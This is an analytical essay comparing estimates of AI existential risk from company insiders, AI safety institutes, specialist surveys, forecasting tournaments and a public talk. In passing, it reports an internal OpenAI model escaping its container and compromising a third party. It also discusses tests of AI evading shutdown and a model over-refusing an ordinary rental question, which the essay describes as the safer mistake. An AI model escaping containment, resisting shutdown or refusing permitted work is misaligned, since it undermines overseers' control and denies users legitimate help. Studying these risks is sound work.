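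The statement gives no probability of catastrophe, and its wording is compatible with almost any. Mann and Amodei both signed it. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, which is worth having even if the chance of needing it is small. In their personal comments, the signatories also mention different dangers. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes that surviving it requires coordination. Christian Ryan of Anthropic is concerned about the liberties of the free world, and Dawn Song of Meta about AI agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

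The number of signatories is hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign. Who signed is more informative. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic, so concern about losing control isn't limited to employees hired to work on that risk.

Staff at AI safety institutes test frontier models, sometimes before release, but have no shares in the companies that make them. Geoffrey Irving discussed the views of the UK AI Security Institute in a March 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He said that he and the institute both think people should be very uncertain about how AI will develop, and that anyone who is 99% sure that there are, or are not, big obstacles ahead is probably wrong. The institute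 treats loss of control as one of three main catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

Irving said that the companies' present safety plans would not reach many "nines" of reliability, where one nine means that something works 90% of the time and two nines mean 99%. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether this implied a p(doom) of at least 10%. Irving declined to answer, explaining that as a civil servant he did not give numbers to such things. Converting the reliability of safety plans into a p(doom) would have been doubtful anyway, because a plan can fail without causing a catastrophe, and a company that never adopted the plan can cause one.

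Irving has since left the institute, for family reasons, and is chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the right time to slow down AI development was "now", and that he thought superintelligence would most probably arrive within two or three years. He still gave no p(doom). He mentioned a model taking over the world "20% of the time" while explaining why alignment failures are harder to correct than capability failures. He made that number up for the explanation, but it could easily be mistaken for his estimate.

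Figures from institute staff would be useful because staff have some of the insiders' access without the financial interest. But they have good reasons to refuse to give them. A minister would find a 10% estimate from a government body hard to ignore and hard to check. Irving said that some of the institute's partners in government dispute the idea of loss of control, and that its researchers are trying to provide evidence about what makes models misbehave. Sceptics are more likely to accept a test result than a probability. The institutes also depend on the companies for access. Gaydio cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute before release.

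### Surveys of AI safety specialists

Surveys avoid one problem with the individual figures, because everyone answers the same question. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with very pessimistic staff, sent a survey to about 117 people who studied the long-term risks of AI. They came from seven groups, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. The respondents gave a median probability of 30%, and a mean of about 40%, that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

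The answers differed greatly by employer, with a mean of 80% among MIRI staff and 21% among OpenAI staff. No one said they worked at DeepMind. These subgroups were tiny, with only five people from MIRI, but the most pessimistic specialists at that time apparently worked outside the companies.

Another survey of specialists from the same year had 75 respondents and found a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. It asked about existential catastrophe from any use of AI, including deliberate misuse, so its figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower. One probable reason is that MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey but only one of 43 in this one. This survey also had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. With groups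 this small, the invitation list and the answer format can easily change a median by a factor of two or three.

The most recent survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk. Attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

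That median is five times the one from published AI researchers, for a very similar event. Selection must explain some of the gap, as the organisers acknowledged. People who think the risk is 0.1% seldom spend their careers on it, and they are even less likely to be invited to a summit about it. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading most of the memos. The complaint was also mainly about how attendees ranked different risks, and a few memos are unlikely to have changed a p(doom) that someone had held for years.

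The respondents disagreed even though they move in the same circles. Nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or more, while others gave estimates as low as the typical AI researcher's. Some of the disagreement came from how they interpreted "disempowerment". One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another would not count a future in which people deliberately handed power to a successor that kept many human values.

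Attendees' expected dates for artificial general intelligence explain only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Two attendees who both expect it in 2033 could easily put the risk at 10% and 60%.

### Company researchers and academics

Severin Field, who also ran the survey on familiarity with AI safety concepts, has tried to find out why company staff and academics see the future so differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews about the automation of AI research, held in August and September 2025. The team invited 182 researchers to talk for 40 to 60 minutes, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The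 interviewers did not ask for a p(doom).

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. Interviewees disagreed more about how close it was. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from gradually improving coding assistants to systems that could do research. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas those will be, which makes it hard to train a model to recognise them.

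Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A former researcher at a frontier AI company said that people inside had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. A current company researcher said that company leaders encouraged staff to discuss these risks, while academics feared losing funding if they raised them. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do.

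These explanations could all be partly true, and the interviews can't show how much each contributes. The sample was small, only one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. Field identified the themes alone. Anthropic's AI system Claude classified each person's position for the charts that compare the groups, which is a minor concern in a study of what staff at Anthropic and its rivals believe. The groups' views also overlapped. One company researcher expected gradual change and rejected the idea that self-improvement would begin suddenly, while a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

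The interviews are most useful for showing where the disagreement starts. If company staff are more worried mainly because they expect automated research sooner, much of the gap concerns Carlsmith's first premise, that dangerous systems will become possible, which outsiders will be able to check within a few years. But the academics who expressed little concern mostly gave technical reasons for doubting an explosion in capabilities, so we learn less from the interviews about what they would think if those technical obstacles disappeared.

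### Does being an insider make an estimate more reliable?

The main reason to trust insiders is that they see how new models behave before anyone else does. Axios argued that it would be reckless not to take company staff seriously, because they work with models the public has not seen. Field recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model that the company used only internally broke out of its container and compromised a third party. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer also expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, which would increase insiders' advantage.

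This access provides good evidence about what models can do and how they currently fail, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because nobody inside the companies has seen one either. Irving makes this point against colleagues who are more optimistic than he is. When he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, the team trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. They then taught it to write poetry, and it wrote racist poems. The good behaviour had not carried over to the new task, and Irving thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be a much bigger change.

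Irving accepts that a modern system may avoid Sparrow's mistake because more capable models generalise better, but he points out that current models still misjudge simple situations. One refused to help him with a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. This example doesn't show much about the risk, since refusing too often is a safer mistake than helping with every request.

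Irving and Amodei were already arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if you trained a model on good behaviour and made it larger, the behaviour would generalise. Irving expected a sudden shift once models passed human level. They had similar access to models, and several generations later Irving still disagrees with the companies for the same reason. Their disagreement looks like a difference in priors about generalisation, and seeing unreleased models has not resolved it.

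It may also affect who stays at the companies. Irving suggests that their staff undergo "evaporative cooling", in which people who distrust generalisation tend to leave and those who remain are more optimistic on average. Suppose eight people on a team put the risk at 10% and two put it at 60%, for a mean of 20%. If those two resign, the mean falls to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. Coxon was not the first to resign. Fortune (2026) notes that several researchers have publicly left AI companies over the past few years with warnings of catastrophe, and a survey of current staff would miss all of them.

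Selection can also push the figures up. Hubinger and Marks chose to work on AI safety, and chose to do it at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned about it. Selection may also explain Marks's observation about senior staff. They may be more worried because they know more, but many probably joined early, when belief in the danger was a stronger reason to choose Anthropic. Selection is a less likely explanation for Coxon's views, because he worked on making models more capable.

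Insiders can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. In 2017 Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance that a failure to solve technical safety problems would permanently ruin much of the future. When he asked a similar question in 2021, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations gave a chance above 10%. Opinions may have shifted between the two dates, as he acknowledged. Still, a claim about what "the people building AI" believe should be based on a survey, even when an insider makes it.

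Coxon says that executives who sound measured in public express more fear in private. If so, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than public statements. Bensinger's anonymous survey did, and one specialist who discussed the results admitted to giving lower numbers when talking to people who might find high ones strange. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including one of published AI researchers, had found lower figures than Bensinger's. The evidence that people in the field are much more pessimistic than they say in public is therefore mixed.

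Financial interests could bias the estimates upward or downward. Hubinger posted his figure weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, in a sale that Axios said could value the company at $2 trillion, and many people took the figure for marketing. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and critics add that strict regulation would protect the largest companies from new competitors. But a warning that leads governments to restrict AI development would reduce the value of every employee's shares. The warning also admits that the company doesn't know how to make its future product safe, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

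The history counts against marketing as the main explanation. OpenAI staff gave a mean of 21% in Bensinger's survey in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and their answers were published without their names. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement, quoted by Klainerman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who have held a view for years, including when it brought them little attention, probably believe it, though they may still be wrong. Financial interest may have more influence on what they think should be done about the risk. Irving observed that company leaders only want to hear about slowing down if everyone else does it too, and called this "a very convenient argument", though he thought it had some merit.

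Field proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, should regularly interview researchers at the leading companies and keep their names secret. This would separate what staff believe from what their employers say in public. It would work better if the interviewers also kept interviewing people after they resigned, and asked everyone for the probability of the same event by the same date. They could then see whether people who leave are more worried than those who stay, and whether staff change their estimates after working with a new model or already held similar ones when they joined.

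## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

In a forecasting tournament, people spend weeks on the questions, write out their reasons and read the reasons of people who disagree, often with money at stake. A survey respondent, by contrast, may spend only a few seconds on the probability of extinction, and company staff who state a figure in public seldom have to defend it to a sceptic. If estimates of p(doom) differ mainly because people answer hastily or don't know the other side's arguments, a tournament should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022.

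### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written rationales with a team. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

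The table shows the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Rose Hadshar published them with the institute.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
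| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of extinction risk is about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratios for the earlier dates deserve little weight, because no forecaster has a track record that could distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 5,000. The estimates for 2100 are easier to take literally, and the two groups' estimates still differ widely for that date.

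Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Teams that argued for low figures pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others answered that an AI might only need to succeed once.

Participants could give a low forecast and still consider the danger important. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

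After the tournament, some participants answered another question, which told them to assume AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people during the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar presents this as a large effect of assuming AGI, but the change of wording could explain much of the increase. The later question asked about human extinction without naming a cause, and 1% and 6% are also the medians that superforecasters and experts in all fields gave for extinction from any cause. Even if assuming AGI caused the whole increase, the superforecasters' 1% with that assumption is only half of the experts' 2% without it, so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive can't be the main reason for the gap between the two groups.

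Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. As evidence for the second explanation, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

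The lack of movement is less puzzling if the participants were Bayesians with different priors, since they could agree on how strong an argument is and still end up with very different estimates. The overestimates are better evidence of a mistake, because participants could have asked others what they thought.

The tournament may also have been a poor setting for persuasion. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls, saying they had never both learned something and changed their mind in a comment thread.

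The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI a leading danger to humanity. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the experts' 3% may be too high to represent AI experts in general. However, the median in the Expert Survey was 5%, which suggests that the tournament experts were not extreme, although the survey's question also covered disempowerment.

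### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider ordinary tournaments a bad fit for existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

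*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would win if they all said 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do the modelling too.

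A more formal version gives each forecaster a private, imperfect signal of the true value, θ. The forecaster then chooses a forecast f to maximise:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching others, and C(e) is the disutility of effort. The best forecast is an average of what the forecaster believes is true and what they expect others to say, weighted by α and π respectively. If everyone's signals are unbiased, a forecaster's own signal is the best guess at both, so the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly.

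This assumption is doubtful for AI risk. Suppose a worried expert believes the risk is 20% but expects the others to average 2%. If α and π are equal, the expert's best forecast is 11%, a figure nobody believes. The tournament avoided this problem by asking people separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. But the score depended only on the predictions, so it measured how well people knew the other participants and not directly how good their own forecasts were.

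Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions they could check within a month, such as oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, the reciprocal scoring group competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which took account of how uncertain people said they were, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes.

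This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder. But matching the superforecasters improved accuracy because the superforecasters were accurate, with a median of −0.87. Nobody knows whether they are accurate about extinction. If they are wrong, reciprocal scoring will reward other people for predicting the superforecasters' error.

It also gives people no reason to use information that others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with public information, but not with the results of secret tests at an AI company.

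In the 2022 tournament, people with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other people's views well, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If predicting other people's views well is a sign of good judgement, the true risk is probably lower than either group's overall median.

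If everyone simply assumed that others think roughly as they do, that alone would produce a link between high scores and low estimates. The best scores would go to the people whose own views were closest to the median, whether or not the median was right. Those people would tend to have low estimates, because the superforecasters gave low figures and made up about half of the participants. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had often discussed forecasting with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk is better.

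### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the tournament with an exchange between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk, to see whether the gap between their estimates would close. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the initial gap doesn't show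 how far apart experts and forecasters usually are.

This time the participants had a much better chance to persuade each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views.

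The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement came largely from the news rather than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, and one of those three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

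Estimates varied widely around each group's median. By the end, the sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The most worried sceptic was much closer to the least worried concerned participant than to most other sceptics.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best few dozen. To rank them, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how far someone should expect the answer to move their estimate. An event that would change someone's estimate a lot still scores low if it is very unlikely to happen.

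Their worked example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will move to 28%, and if it doesn't, to 15.7%. For a prior p and a posterior q, the size of the move is:

D(q) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 for the move to 28% and 0.00267 for the move to 15.7%. Alice's value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

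0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

The best possible question would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen and would score 0.217, so this question provides about 2% of the information she could gain. The concerned group's best questions had similarly low scores.

The next table shows some of the questions, with each group's median estimates. "If yes" and "if no" are the estimated probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer to the question turns out to be yes or no. The numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent because the medians can come from different people.

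| Question, with an answer by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance of yes | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
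| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers changed their minds, it would greatly reassure the concerned participants but would not affect the median sceptic. This could be conformity, though Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take the change as a sign of important new evidence. Either way, the two groups trust different people to interpret the evidence.

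Many popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group would learn nothing from finding out whether American economic growth averages 4% a year, whether AI writes academic articles and successful apps, or whether the US government requires tests before companies deploy AI. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel maths problems than the concerned group did, but neither group expected this to change its estimate much.

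The question about replication and shutdown was the best at bringing the two sides together. The organisers named METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as one possible judge. If the testers found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. If years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

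The figure is so small partly because low estimates leave little room for expected change. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to moving to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%. Participants may also have imagined different events for the same question. If asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless test that only technically counts. Their priors would then affect the likelihood ratio as well as their starting estimate.

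The 5% figure is for a single question. The organisers did not ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, so we don't know how much of the gap several pieces of bad or good news would close.

### Why the disagreement lasted

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the groups' disagreement: they misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or had different worldviews that go beyond AI.

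Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account omitted a concerned participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. This is the reverse of the sceptics' own argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

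Disagreement about the next few years also explains little of the gap between the groups, if participants correctly predicted how they would update. The groups often drew different conclusions from the same development, so they could have agreed on what would happen and still disagreed about the risk.

Long-run expectations explain much more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100: the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expect centuries in which AI is better than people at most work but people are still in charge. Some of them thought physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks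 would still need humans.

This helps explain why the groups' medians were so close, at 30% and 40%, on the wider set of harms over the next thousand years. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. Several sceptics disliked that label, and one described a 1% risk as high. A government could reasonably conclude from their 0.12% that they think there is more time to prepare, but not that they think AI is safe.

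The groups also differed in what they accepted as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, so a test result could raise their median tenfold, while a theoretical solution to alignment would not change it. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as part of a deeper difference in worldview, along with the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

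One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI may be special pleading. Another suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument about AI risk isn't good enough.

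The third reader has a point, but it has less force here than on an ordinary question. The sceptics' records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years. On the tournament's near-term questions, the two kinds of participant have so far done about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The failure to persuade the sceptics shows that the argument does not convince everyone who understands it. A different prior about how fast the world can change would be enough to leave them unconvinced, even if the argument were sound.

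### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, open from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the same kind of catastrophe as the tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Under slow progress AI is merely a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

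| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.

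The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a war or pandemic without AI is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers from other sources would exist even without AI. Part of this disagreement is about how to classify deaths. If an AI system helps someone design a virus, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics.

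These experts seem less worried than those in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress. A panel member who accepted both medians and gave slow and rapid progress a 50% chance each would put it at 6%. The comparison can't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the two groups contain different people and the tournament's experts included researchers who had made existential risk their career.

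Superforecasters thought smaller AI disasters were more likely than experts did. Panel respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. In the tournament, superforecasters had given much lower probabilities of extinction than experts had. They seem more doubtful that AI accidents would grow to threaten everyone (Carlsmith's fifth premise) than that the accidents will happen.

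None of these questions covers permanent disempowerment. The panel's closest question was about democracy in the ten largest economies, of which only China and Russia are currently authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change could be reversible, and humans would still hold power, so the question is at most a partial substitute.

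Another of the panel's questions shows how much can depend on exact wording. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

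### An audience before and after a talk

Experienced forecasters hardly moved in eight weeks, but newcomers may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tested this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author with Yudkowsky of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event.

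The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This exaggerates the change, because 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

How much people moved depended on how much they already knew. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports these results by respondents' own description of their familiarity with the arguments:

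| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. Someone who already knows an argument has allowed for it in their prior, so hearing it again should not move them. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers were more impressed by a confident speaker. Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. That is a large increase after an hour on a question that divides people who have studied it for years. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, too few to show that experts tend to become less worried.

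The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, probably attracted people who were already worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People may also have felt some pressure to give higher answers after listening to Soares, a co-author of the study. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic. If an equally good talk by a sceptic lowered newcomers' estimates by 12 points, the study's result would mainly show that newcomers follow the last speaker they heard.

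Measured in odds, the Harvard audience moved about as far as the people in the 2023 exchange. The audience's mean rose by a factor of about 1.3. In the exchange, the sceptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.3.

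## Weighing and combining the estimates

The groups still disagreed after months of debate, so anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how much weight to give each group. The best reason to trust one group over another would be a good record on similar questions. Nobody has a record on human extinction, but participants in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts about the near future, and we now know some of the outcomes.

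### Who was right about 2022 to 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that on these questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3%.

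Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to happen score well in a quiet period, and scores from such a period can't show who would notice a break in the trend.

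On four questions about AI, the trend did break. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
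| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, this result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65, which would move someone from even odds to 98% confidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But multiplying is only correct if the four results were independent. They all came from language models improving faster than people expected, so the true ratio is probably much lower.

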